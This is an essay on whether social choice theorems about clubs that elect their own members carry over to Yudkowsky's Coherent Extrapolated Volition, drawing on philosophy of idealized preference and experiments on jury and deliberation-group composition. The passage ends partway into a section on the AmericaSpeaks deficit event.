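# Do results about groups that vote on their own membership apply to extrapolated volition?

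## What a voting group and an extrapolation base have in common

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Theorists usually take the group as given and ask what rule it should use. But many groups also decide who belongs to them, and membership in such a group is called *endogenous*. For example, academies elect fellows, and law firms take on partners who then vote on the next partners.

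Some proposals for what a very powerful AI should do have the same structure. The AI would act on what a certain set of people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Those idealized wishes could include wishes about whom else to count, so the set would in effect vote on its own membership. Whether theorems about clubs hold for such a set depends on the details of the theorem and the proposal.

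### A club that elects its members

A hypothetical chess club has three members, Ann, Ben and Carla, and admits any candidate who gets votes from at least half the members. Dora and Emil apply. Ann and Ben like Dora and can't stand Emil, while Carla wants Emil. With three members, a candidate needs two votes, so Dora joins and Emil stays out.

Next year the club has four members, and two votes are still enough to admit someone. Dora likes Emil, so she and Carla vote him in. If Carla, Dora and Emil agree about most things, they now have three of the five votes on most later questions, including whom to admit next and whether the club should keep playing chess. Ann and Ben have lost their original majority through their own votes, even though no one changed their mind about anyone.

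A social choice theorist would first ask where the membership settles. If Ann and Ben vote without looking ahead, they will admit Dora, so the club of three can't last. If they look ahead, and dislike Emil more than they like Dora, they turn Dora away and the club stays at three. The next question is who ends up in control. In this club, it is somebody other than the founding majority. The theorist would also ask which rules are possible. Unanimity would let Ann block Emil forever, but it would also let Carla block Dora. The theorist would want to know whether there is a rule under which nobody ever has a reason to vote against a person they like. In *Voting for Voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev modelled clubs and learned societies of this sort and found that some members do best by delaying a friend's admission or voting for an enemy.

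### What a person would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes a person's *decision* from their *volition* with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, and his volition is box B, because that is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

An *extrapolated volition* is what a person would want under stated idealized conditions, such as knowing more and having thought longer. In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives three main directions for extrapolation: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, with some gain in self-control.

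Extrapolation is harder than the box example makes it look. Yudkowsky next supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred's volition is on the code of an AI. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on accidents along the way. Yudkowsky calls that unpredictability *spread*. He calls self-contradiction *muddle* (you wouldn't want a banana if you got one, and you'd complain if you didn't), and he uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. A club member who returns a ballot has voted yes or no, but a volition with enough spread on a question may not yield a definite vote.

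### From one person to humanity

*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on. His definition has several clauses. "Knew more" covers the case of Fred and the boxes. "Thought faster" covers the better plan you would have seen with another week to think. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers a Fred who wants to murder Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

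The next clause, "had grown up farther together", matters most for the comparison with clubs. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person you would become "if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell". People predictably affect one another, so the extrapolation has to model them doing so, partly for accuracy and partly because he thinks social forces help to make people nicer. This means that what Fred's volition turns out to be can depend on the company in which the extrapolation has him grow up. It might depend on that company even for questions about the company, such as who else should get a say. Nothing of the kind happened to Ann or Ben. (Yudkowsky also leaves open whether the people you grow up with, in the extrapolation, have to be the same people whose wishes the AI counts.)

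The word "coherent" restricts what the AI would act on. It should leave options open where volitions diverge or where the future course of humanity is unpredictable. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

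The last clauses let the procedure revise itself. Yudkowsky calls the rule that the programmers write the *initial dynamic*. Its main purpose is to work out what rule people would want in its place, and he calls this rewriting *renormalization*. The successor could be a better way of extrapolating, a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all. Yudkowsky allows for this because the programmers will make mistakes and shouldn't lock them in.

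Yudkowsky changed his mind about how much agreement a rewrite would take while he was finishing the essay. He decided that a sufficiently strong win should be able to replace the initial dynamic outright, because compromise is almost impossible to get rid of if you have to compromise on getting rid of it. He didn't put a number on "sufficiently strong", which makes it hard to apply a voting theorem, since such theorems depend on the exact rule.

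CEV is still debated, though its own proponents don't offer it as a plan for the near future. Yudkowsky says on Arbital that it is too hard for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI and might suit a second. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it "our own stab" at the question of whose values an AI should serve, and mostly a distraction while nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal. *Position* (2026) also looks to what people would choose on reflection rather than what they do choose, but objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem" and prefers a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the framing altogether, arguing that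 people's actual morality is the thick, particular morality of their own culture. The wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, lists a post from April 2026 titled "Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad".

### The membership vote inside CEV

The *extrapolation base*, or just *base*, is the set of individuals whose extrapolated volitions the AI counts. CEV starts with living humans. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that base to be final, and would let the majority volition choose whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees on the next round of renormalization". The present base would be electing new members, and if it admitted the chimpanzees, their extrapolated volitions would presumably count in the round after.

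Members can also lose their place. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of people care about niceness once extrapolated, and the other 80% form one coherent bloc. The bloc might then rewrite the initial dynamic to include only itself. He calls this "a real possibility" and declines to rule it out in the code, because a programmer who fixed the result in advance would replace humanity's judgement with their own. The most he allows is a Last Judge, a person who looks at the outcome and can only answer yes or no.

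Why not begin with a wider base? Yudkowsky gives three replies about mammals on Arbital:

1. Including them could be an error that the programmers would set in stone. If nearly everyone would favour inclusion on reflection, their volitions can bring it about later.
2. Extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes. They could outvote the humans and choose a world in which existing animals become God-Emperors over other, suffering animals.
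3. Mammals aren't sponsoring the project, and they won't get angry at being left out. "Everyone now alive", meaning every living human, is a simple line that people with conflicting interests might all accept.

He treats the dead similarly (a supermajority of volitions could decide to add the physicist Leo Szilard), but he counts infants and uncontacted tribes from the start, although they can neither help nor hinder the project. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a milder version of the third reply, in which living humans are "the obvious default coordination point" rather than an ideal. Other creatures still have some influence there because humans care about them, so a chimpanzee could fare quite well without a vote.

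The second reply repeats the chess club case, with the animals in Dora's position. If they are admitted, they help choose what comes next. The first reply is weaker because it assumes that a mistaken admission is harder to undo than a mistaken exclusion. That's plausible when newcomers have enough votes to defend their place. But in Yudkowsky's 80% case a majority throws people out, so being admitted doesn't guarantee staying. And a base of living humans might never admit the chimpanzees, even if a somewhat larger base would have been glad to see them admitted.

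In the later account, Yudkowsky was willing to put one filter on the base. The AI would first extrapolate everyone, then ask the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors for a yes or no on the result. After a no, it would start again with all living humans but discard decision processes that, given unchecked power, wouldn't care about anyone else's welfare. The same check would apply to the second result, and another no would mean shutdown. Here a small group can trigger an expulsion from a much larger one, under a criterion the programmers wrote.

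### Who should decide

Political philosophers call the question of who should have a say in a decision for it to count as democratic the *democratic boundary problem*. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) names two main answers, the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom the decision affects, and the all-subjected principle, which gives one to everyone who is subject to it. Voting on the question doesn't solve the problem, because someone must first decide who votes. The designer of an AI that acts on people's combined views faces this as a practical choice, which Baum (2020) calls *standing*. The designer must also choose how to measure each person's views and how to combine them. Baum argues that designers can't avoid any of these three choices, because society has no single aggregate ethical view for them to find. A commenter under the Arbital page similarly objects to using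 living humans as the default. One person could want equal weight for everyone alive, another for every creature that anyone can plausibly extrapolate, another for every human who ever lived, and a rich person might prefer weight by current influence. The commenter doubts that any of these options stands out enough to settle the disagreement.

### Four differences

People have applied social choice theory to CEV before. LessWrong lists a 2011 post on Arrow's impossibility theorem and a 2013 post on Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Both theorems assume a fixed population. The results about clubs let the population change, which makes them tempting here, but Barberà and colleagues had learned societies in mind and don't extend their conclusions to extrapolated volitions. Four differences could prevent those conclusions from carrying over.

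1. Club members' preferences stay put. Ann's opinion of Emil is the same whether the club has three members or five, and the models usually give each member one fixed ranking of possible memberships. An extrapolated volition may change with the company in which the extrapolation has a person grow up, so adding a member could alter how the old members vote as well as adding a vote.

2. Some models let an unhappy member resign and take a known payoff outside. Nobody can resign from a world that a superintelligent AI is reshaping. One of Yudkowsky's questioners wanted dissenting minorities to have power at least over themselves. Yudkowsky answered that building this in would settle a moral question in advance, and that a collective rule can later turn itself into an individual one, while the reverse is impossible. So the base could grant people a way out, but they don't start with one.

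3. Clubs count ballots, and a ballot can misreport what the voter wants. An AI would compute volitions from what it knows about people's minds, which seems to leave no room for strategic voting. Yudkowsky wasn't so sure. In the contributor check on Arbital, the AI has to delete any worry that an extrapolated person has about being checked, so that the check can't influence the extrapolation. If that precaution is needed, computed volitions can be strategic too.

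4. Ann and Ben have to live with Emil, year after year, in a club that really passes through each stage of its membership. An extrapolation could run through many rounds before the AI does anything: as Yudkowsky puts it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Nobody need live under the intermediate bases, so a result that depends on impatience, or on the cost of a bad year, may have nothing to work on. The contrast isn't perfectly clean, since Yudkowsky also hopes that people will do some real growing up under CEV and eventually vote for themselves.

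## How an idealized volition can depend on who is included

Club members' opinions of each other stay the same when the membership changes, but extrapolated volitions may change with it. It's easy to mistake a changed vote for a changed opinion, so it helps to record both.

### One ranking per person, or one per person and base

Ann votes for Dora when she doesn't look ahead and against her when she does. In both cases, she ranks the club of four with Dora first, the original three second, and the club of five with Dora and Emil last. This fixed ranking of possible groups is her *preferences about membership*, written *R*(Ann). We can usually work out what the club will do from each person's ranking, the voting rule, and how far ahead people look.

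A *membership-dependent volition* is one whose ranking of options changes with who is in the base. If Ann has such a volition, describing it takes a separate ranking, *R*(Ann, *B*), for every base *B* that could contain her.

Suppose Ann begins as the only member of the base. If she is extrapolated alone, she comes to think that one person shouldn't decide everything, and she wants Ben included. If she is extrapolated with Ben, she argues with him for the equivalent of decades and becomes convinced that he shouldn't have a vote. Ben wants them both to stay in the base.

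| Base | Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| {Ann} | {Ann, Ben} above {Ann} | not counted |
| {Ann, Ben} | {Ann} above {Ann, Ben} | {Ann, Ben} above {Ann} |

No fixed ranking can describe Ann here. It would have to put one of the two bases on top, and whichever it put there, it would get her vote wrong in one row of the table. (You might object that a fully informed Ann would know what Ben is like without living with him. That's the start of the best argument against dependence, and it comes up below.)

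Relabelling the options doesn't restore a fixed ranking of groups. Suppose Ann ranks moves instead of groups, so that "go from {Ann} to {Ann, Ben}" and "stay at {Ann, Ben}" are different items. She then has a single consistent list, but it only combines her separate rankings for each starting group. A theorem that relies on a fixed ranking of groups uses the same comparison between two groups wherever the club starts, and a list of moves doesn't contain that comparison.

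The voting results can sometimes apply to Ann even if her preferences depend on who is included. A fixed ranking can reproduce her preferences between staying at each base that contains her and moving to each alternative, as long as those preferences never form a cycle. If living with Ben changed only her views on music, or on groups that nobody would ever propose, the results could treat her as an ordinary club member.

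Philosophers of well-being have a one-person version of this problem, in which your ranking of possible lives depends on which life you lead. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* concludes that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. Bykvist also gives up the idea that your preferences over two lives determine which is better for you. Applied to bases, this would mean judging {Ann, Ben} by how Ann and Ben feel once they're both in it, and ignoring what Ann alone thinks of it. In the example, Ann is unhappy with whichever base she's in, so we'd have to compare how unhappy she is in each, which a ranking doesn't record.

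### How the base can change what its members want

Who is in the base could affect Ann's ranking in at least three ways: it could determine whom she deliberates with, whether she knows that she counts, and who has a say in how the extrapolation is done.

**Deliberation.** Yudkowsky pictures the extrapolation as a detailed attempt to model individual minds and how they interact. He concedes that social interaction is probably too complex to predict in the real world, but thinks individual volition is no easier. He hopes that company will make people nicer, but describes a case where it makes them worse. Instead of throwing out the nice 20%, the 80% bloc of selfish people might "ensure that the 20% also grew into selfish bastards". The 20% would keep their votes but vote with the bloc, though in better company they would have voted against it.

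An AI that knows Ben's arguments can present them to Ann without Ben being there, so a change of mind that comes only from hearing a good argument needn't depend on the base. The AI can't so easily reproduce the other effects of living together. Ann may grow fond of Ben, want his good opinion, or pick up his habits. How strong such effects are is partly an empirical question, and experiments that vary the make-up of real discussion groups can help answer it.

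Economists have models in which surroundings shape tastes. Samuel Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, surveyed how markets and other institutions affect the values and tastes of the people who live under them. It is awkward to judge an institution by how well it satisfies people's preferences when it helped produce some of them. A base's approval of its own membership would be suspect for the same reason.

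Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, modelled the process with two traits, *a* and *b*. A parent with trait *a* succeeds in passing it on directly with probability *d*(*a*). If the parent fails, the child copies an adult chosen at random. When a fraction *q* of adults have trait *a*, the parent's child ends up with it with probability

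*d*(*a*) + (1 − *d*(*a*)) × *q*.

Suppose the parent passes on the trait half the time. If 20% of adults share the trait, the child acquires it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. If 60% of adults share it, the probability is 80%. The increase comes entirely from the other adults, since the parent is equally persuasive in both cases.

From one generation to the next, the share of people with trait *a* changes by *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*(*a*) − *d*(*b*)), where *q* is the current share and *d* is the chance that parents with a given trait pass it on directly. Bisin and Verdier let parents choose how hard they try to pass on their trait. If parents in a minority try harder because their children are less likely to pick up the trait from neighbours, the population settles at a mixture. In this model, then, people can live together indefinitely without coming to want the same things, which is a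 reason for caution about the hope that growing up farther together will bring agreement. But the model is about children whose tastes are still forming, and none of them gets any wiser, so it doesn't show whether well-informed adults would be as impressionable.

An extrapolated person who expects the AI to act on her conclusions might reach different conclusions from someone who doesn't. Yudkowsky addresses a similar problem on Arbital, where he has the AI remove any worry about the contributors' veto, since someone who expected the veto would have a reason to settle on something milder than she really wants. He calls this a "UDT influence", after updateless decision theory, in which agents take into account that others are predicting their choices.

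The procedure doesn't remove Ann's knowledge that she is a member, and that knowledge could matter in similar ways. She might feel responsible for the people left out, or she might become greedy. If she knows that the next round could remove her, she might try to please whoever will vote on it.

An AI could delete that knowledge too, and Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes a partial way to do this. He tells anyone who wants the world for themselves that he will strike their name out of their advice before reading it, which means they can recommend only a general policy. The same treatment would stop Ann from proposing that the base should be whoever Ann likes. But she could still describe a group that happens to fit her and her friends, so the AI would have to remove much more than names. Hiding the fact of whether Ann counts would also leave her less informed about the question she is voting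 on, while CEV is supposed to extrapolate people who know more than they do now.

CEV should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which gives people a say over the method. For a single person, Fred, the AI checks whether he wants a given desire to count as part of his volition before it works out what his volition is. Fred's choice affects only Fred. But Yudkowsky also allows collective choices about method. The joint volition might decide that some social influences, such as the most appealing possible trash-talk TV show, aren't worth extrapolating. If it wanted to give more weight to wise and kind people, which Yudkowsky would dislike, a majority vote of extrapolated volitions would have to decide what "wise" and "kind" mean.

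Changing the voters can therefore change how the AI extrapolates everybody. Suppose Ann's and Ben's objection to Emil is an old grudge. Ann, Ben and Carla are the base, and they vote two to one to let grudges count. Then two newcomers join who think grudges shouldn't count, and the vote goes three to two the other way. The AI now extrapolates Ann and Ben without their grudge, and their extrapolated selves are happy to have Emil. This can happen even if Ann and Ben have never heard of the newcomers.

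This channel is the hardest to close because Yudkowsky wants it open, so that the people being extrapolated can correct the programmers' mistakes.

### The people who count and the people for company

The *interaction set* is the set of individuals among whom the extrapolation imagines a person growing and deliberating. So far, Ann's has consisted of her fellow members of the base, but a designer could choose it separately. For example, a project could count only its contributors but imagine each of them growing up among all of humanity, or it could count everyone but extrapolate each person alone.

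This choice can affect whether the voting results apply. If the AI imagines Ann in the same company no matter whom it counts, adding Ben to the base doesn't give her anyone new to talk to, so deliberation doesn't make her ranking depend on the base. If the designer also fixes the method of extrapolation in advance, and knowing that she counts doesn't change what Ann wants, then her ranking *R*(Ann, *B*) is the same for every *B*. Theorems that need fixed preferences could then apply, if their other premises hold.

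Nick Tarleton has described a version of CEV that comes close to this, quoted in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88. The AI first extrapolates each person separately, "by factual correction and reflection". The extrapolated people then negotiate over what the superintelligence should do. Who is included affects the deal they reach, as it does in a club, but not the values each person brings to the negotiation. The drawback is that each person develops alone, in something like the padded cell that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

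Some passages in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay distinguish the two sets. In one, he considers what advice he would give to terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly didn't want to ruin the future, and what advice they would give him. He thinks they would tell him to extrapolate an Eliezer who "had grown up farther together with humanity". Here the base is one person, who is imagined growing up with everyone else. Including the rest of the world in the extrapolation is a further piece of advice, which the terrorists give because they still don't trust him.

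Other passages don't separate whose volition counts from who those people grow up with. Yudkowsky's fallbacks in case humanity's volition turns out badly include an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse people "in the 99% niceness bracket". The nice people there are the ones whose volition counts, and they also grow up with one another. Similarly, the selfish 80% who might corrupt the other 20% are themselves among the people whose volition is extrapolated.

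His reasons for including company at all, accuracy and niceness, don't settle it either. Fred will interact with many creatures who have no vote, such as his dog, so accuracy favours a wide interaction set that doesn't change with the base. Niceness is a reason to choose good company, and that group might be narrower than the base or unrelated to it.

Yudkowsky's later account on Arbital seems to depend less on other people. A person alone with a good library could in principle go a long way in all three of the directions in which he extrapolates volition. But he doesn't say that he has dropped the requirement of growing up together, and the page isn't a full specification.

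The ambiguity does no harm in the first round of CEV, when living humans are both the base and the natural company, but it matters when the base changes. If humanity votes to include chimpanzees, Yudkowsky's wording doesn't settle whether the AI then re-extrapolates Fred as someone who grew up among chimpanzees with a say in the future. If it does, Fred's opinion of chimpanzee membership may change because of the vote he has just cast. If it doesn't, at least that source of change is gone. But a designer can't guarantee that it will stay gone, because CEV lets the base rewrite the method of extrapolation, and a later base could rewrite the company too.

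### Would full information make company irrelevant?

Ann's two rankings differed because living with Ben taught her something about him. A fully informed Ann would have known it from the start. If all such differences come from missing facts or poor reasoning, idealization removes them, so her ranking is the same in every base.

The philosopher Michael Smith gave the best-known defence of this kind of agreement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith wanted to explain how moral judgements can be objective and still move people to act. According to Hubin's *Converging on values* (1999), Smith holds that your normative reasons depend on what a fully rational agent would want done in your actual situation. Those reasons are the same for everyone only if all fully rational agents want the same thing, so Smith needs their desires to converge. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*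 (1999) separates Smith's claim that normative reason claims can't be true unless fully rational creatures would converge from his claim that we have reason to "have some confidence" that they would.

Only the second claim helps here. The first could be true even if nobody converged, in which case there would be no normative reasons of Smith's kind. Smith supports the second by pointing out that people often come to agree after moral argument, and he thinks the best explanation is that they're converging on moral truths. But people who argue with each other are in each other's company, so we'd also expect them to agree if company shapes what people want. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether they would have reached the same conclusions separately.

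Sobel finds neither claim adequately justified, and Hubin is pessimistic that rational agents would converge. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith himself says he was wrong in his earlier book about what makes intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) open to reasoned criticism, and he looks for a better answer in the metaphysics of agency. This reopens the question of how reason would lead people with different basic desires to converge, though it doesn't amount to giving up convergence.

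If Smith were right, every fully rational member would want the same thing, so it would hardly matter who was in the base. A defender of fixed rankings needs only the weaker claim that Ann would reach the same ranking whoever else was included, even if Ben always reached a different one. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating moral preferences*, considers idealized advisors who still disagree, and treats this as a problem of combining their rankings, one that social choice theorists have "little explored". Combining rankings is hard even when each advisor has only one.

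Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting coherence are more modest than Smith's. Some disagreements rest on different guesses about facts or on bad solutions to problems, and those should shrink as people know more and think faster. Others rest on impulses that people would rather not have. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. In his example, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, so the two men's wishes agree.

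But two groups' hatreds can cancel out, making the total kind, without the groups converging or ceasing to hate each other. If one group is then removed from the base, nothing cancels the other's hatred. So coherence in Yudkowsky's sense could depend heavily on who is included, even if each person's volition didn't.

Yudkowsky allows that extrapolation can lead to different outcomes. When he imagines Fred the hunter-gatherer learning enough to design an AI, he says that different "Everett branches" of Fred (versions of him whose histories split through quantum chance) would probably write different AIs. These Freds all start with the same brain, so if chance events during his education are enough to make them diverge, a different set of companions presumably could too. On Arbital, Yudkowsky expects extrapolated humans to agree that they don't want a superintelligence to turn them into paperclips,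 though their wishes about pizza toppings may still differ. I guess the question of chimpanzee votes falls somewhere between these two cases, with agreement that chimpanzees shouldn't suffer and much less agreement on whether they should help run things.

Learning the same facts can bring people to agree because the order in which they learn them needn't matter. Yudkowsky's analogy on Arbital is two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but would both accept the answer you get by applying probability theory to the evidence. A reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule on two experiments reaches the same probability whichever result she sees first. But order can matter for experiences that change what you care about. If a year with Ben makes Ann impatient with Carla, and a year with Carla makes her impatient with Ben, her opinions after both years can depend on which came first.

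In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel uses this to argue against the idea that what's good for you is what you'd want if fully informed. As Muehlhauser and crazy88 reconstruct it, the argument needs two premises: you can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. The obvious fix is to have the idealized person forget each life before starting the next, then get all the memories back at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, and that the process might drive the person mad.

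The same repair for bases would extrapolate Ann with every possible group of people, wipe her memory each time, and then let her remember all the upbringings and compare them. But the Ann who remembers them all is not the same as any Ann who had only one, and she may no longer be able to see Ben as the Ann who grew up with him did.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions whether anyone could occupy the "birds-eye point of view" from which we imagine comparing our possible lives. In a review, Norlin (1995) explains her point with ice cream. You can choose licorice over peach without changing your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives might have no personality left with which to prefer one. Norlin thinks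 Rosati hasn't shown that such an advisor is impossible, and he notes that her arguments don't apply to a weaker standard, on which a person is fully informed when she knows everything *she* is capable of knowing. That standard may save the theory of well-being, but it doesn't make rankings fixed, since what Ann is capable of appreciating could itself depend on whom she grew up with.

Sobel and Rosati give good reasons to doubt that information alone guarantees one ranking per person. But they don't show that the company of other people would change anyone's view of who should count. An AI might also be able to judge a life without living it.

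Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest another way to get a single answer from one person. The AI simulates many versions of her, with different starting times and paths of development, and seats some of them in a parliament where they vote and trade. A parliament of Anns could include one who grew up with Ben, one who grew up with Carla and one who grew up alone. If the parliament ranked options consistently and its seats didn't depend on who was in the base, Ann would again have fixed preferences about membership. But someone has to choose which Anns get seats, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 worry that a random selection might lead to "a vote by the mad". If the AI seats only Anns who grew up with the current members, changing the members changes the parliament, and probably its vote on Ben.

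## What real deliberation shows about the effect of group composition

Ann's change of mind about Ben is a made-up example. If real people reached the same considered views whoever they talked to, we'd have less reason to expect their extrapolated selves' views to depend on the group, and one obstacle to using the theorems about clubs would be smaller. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether the group affects people's views, using mock jurors and members of the public who spend a day discussing policy.

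### A changed verdict and a changed mind

A group's decision can change with its membership in two ways. A new member's vote can change the verdict, as when Emil got into the chess club because Dora had joined and voted for him, while Ann, Ben and Carla voted as they would have without her. A new member can also change the minds of existing members, as would have happened if a year of Dora's company had led Ann to favor Emil.

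Changing a group's members can change its verdict without changing anyone's mind, and only a changed mind counts as membership dependence. The voting theorems already cover changed verdicts. Many findings that sound relevant here, such as different juries convicting at different rates, may show only changed verdicts.

Because we can't send the same Ann into two groups with her memory wiped in between, the next best method is to assign many people at random to groups of different make-up and compare similar people across them. If their views end up different on average, the make-up of their groups is the likely cause.

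### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met in separate groups. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three topics and the conservatives more conservative.

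Psychologists call this *group polarization*. People who already lean one way lean further after talking among themselves. The members of a group also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), which seems to draw on the same meetings, reports that both effects appeared even in anonymous statements of opinion, so people weren't only changing what they said in front of the group.

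The participants seem to have changed their minds, since the same people gave their opinions before and after the discussions. It's also hard to attribute the result to a general effect of discussion, because the two cities moved in opposite directions. But every group was like-minded, so we can't tell how much of a Boulder liberal's shift came from talking only to liberals and how much would have happened in any group. The sample was also small, at 63 people, and people in the same discussion influence each other, so they provide less evidence than 63 separate individuals would.

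### Mixed and all-White mock juries

Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, did compare all-White groups with racially mixed ones. He recruited 200 people in a Michigan county, most of them while they were on jury duty, and formed 29 six-person mock juries. About half were all White, and the rest had four White and two Black members. Each jury watched a 30-minute video summary of the real trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

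The most useful measurement came before the jurors discussed the case, when they could already see who else was in their group. Each juror privately wrote down whether they would vote guilty. In the all-White groups, 50.5% said they would, compared with 33.8% of the White jurors and 23.3% of the Black jurors in the mixed groups.

Sommers doesn't calculate how much of the difference between the two kinds of jury comes from new votes and how much from changed minds, but it is easy to do so from his percentages.

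| Six-person jury | Guilty votes from White jurors | Guilty votes from Black jurors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All White | 3.03 | none | 3.03 |
| Mixed, if White jurors voted as they did in all-White groups | 2.02 | 0.47 | 2.49 |
| Mixed, as the jurors actually voted | 1.35 | 0.47 | 1.82 |

Replacing two White jurors with two Black jurors removes about half a guilty vote. The remaining four jurors also vote differently, which removes another two-thirds of a vote. So more than half of the total difference comes from jurors changing their minds, although with 200 people the exact split is uncertain. A theorist who assumed that each juror's opinion was fixed would have expected the mixed jury to be more lenient, but would have missed the larger part of the effect.

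Persuasion can't be the explanation either, because nobody had yet tried to persuade anyone. Sommers suspects that sitting in a mixed group reminded White jurors that they wanted to avoid prejudice. Expecting to justify themselves to the group may also have made them think harder. He couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that they wanted the others' approval.

The implications for extrapolated volition depend on which explanation is right. If White jurors already care about being fair and need only a reminder, an extrapolation that makes people know themselves better could provide it, and they would reach the same opinion whoever else was in the group. If they instead want the approval of whoever is in the room, knowing themselves better wouldn't necessarily remove that desire.

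Before the trial, Sommers gave half the juries a questionnaire about racism and their own possible biases, and gave the other half a neutral one. Of the jurors who answered the questions on race, 34.4% said guilty, compared with 47.1% of the others. So answering a few questions had an effect of roughly the same order as changing who else was on the jury.

If a group's composition affected its members only as a reminder, it would probably matter less to people who had just been reminded. Sommers found no significant sign of this. But an experiment of this size could easily miss such a difference, and a second reminder may add to the effect of the first.

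Group composition also affected the discussions. White jurors in mixed groups each raised an average of 5.3 new facts about the case, compared with 4.3 in all-White groups, and made 0.7 factual errors instead of 1.2. Racism came up in five all-White juries, and each time someone objected that it wasn't relevant. Someone objected in only two of the nine mixed juries where it came up. Much of this difference should disappear under idealization, since an AI that knows the case facts can correct everyone's mistakes and doesn't have to drop a subject because a juror is uncomfortable.

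The final verdicts are too lopsided to show more than very little about the effect of group composition. Sixteen juries acquitted, twelve failed to agree and one convicted. The experiment also used only one case, one county and one racial mix. Sommers thinks a mixed jury would be unlikely to make White jurors worry about prejudice if the defendant were White.

Real trials end in actual verdicts, but it is harder to see which jurors changed their minds. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) examines felony trials in two Florida counties, where the mix of people in the jury pool varies from day to day more or less by chance. When the pool had no Black members, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than White defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool had at least one Black member.

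That's a large effect, with real defendants. But a Black person in the pool might serve on the jury and vote to acquit, which would change the verdict. They might also change the other jurors' minds, by persuading them or just by being there. Or they might never serve, but change which other people the lawyers reject. Conviction rates combine these possibilities, which may be enough for deciding how to select juries but not for telling whether *R*(Ann, *B*) varies with *B*.

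### Random tables at deliberative polls

A *deliberative poll* is meant to show what the public would think if it were better informed. Participants receive a factual briefing, talk in small groups with a moderator, question a balanced panel of experts, and answer a survey at the start and the end. They don't have to reach a joint decision, so a group verdict can't be mistaken for a change in individual opinion.

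*The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, covers three experiments by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues. In 2004 and 2005, they randomly assigned 3,128 Americans to 330 discussion groups. In the first experiment, groups of 6 to 13 people spent half a day on economics and half a day on national security. The other two experiments also varied group size, how active the moderators were, and whether people learned each other's survey answers.

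The opinions of the rest of the group affected individual opinions on only 4 of 34 questions. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold for significance, they should expect one or two such results by chance. Neither group size nor telling people what the others had answered made a difference. J-PAL concludes that it's possible to set up a discussion in which composition doesn't matter, though the experiments couldn't show which features of the set-up were responsible.

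This is the best evidence for treating people's preferences as fixed. The experiments are far larger than those in Colorado and Michigan, and random assignment meant the groups differed only by chance. But chance rarely produces extreme groups. If half the population is conservative, about nine in ten random groups of ten will have between three and seven conservatives, and only about one in 500 will be all on the same side. So a null result here is compatible with a strong effect in Boulder. The participants were also much more likely than the average American to have a college degree, and they may have been harder to sway.

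Another large event with a similar design had a different result. In June 2010, the organization AmericaSpeaks held a day of discussions about the US budget deficit for nearly 3,000 people in nineteen cities. It seated them at random at tables of about ten. Each table had a neutral moderator and reading material from across the political spectrum. Participants rated six ways of reducing the deficit when they arrived and again at the end.

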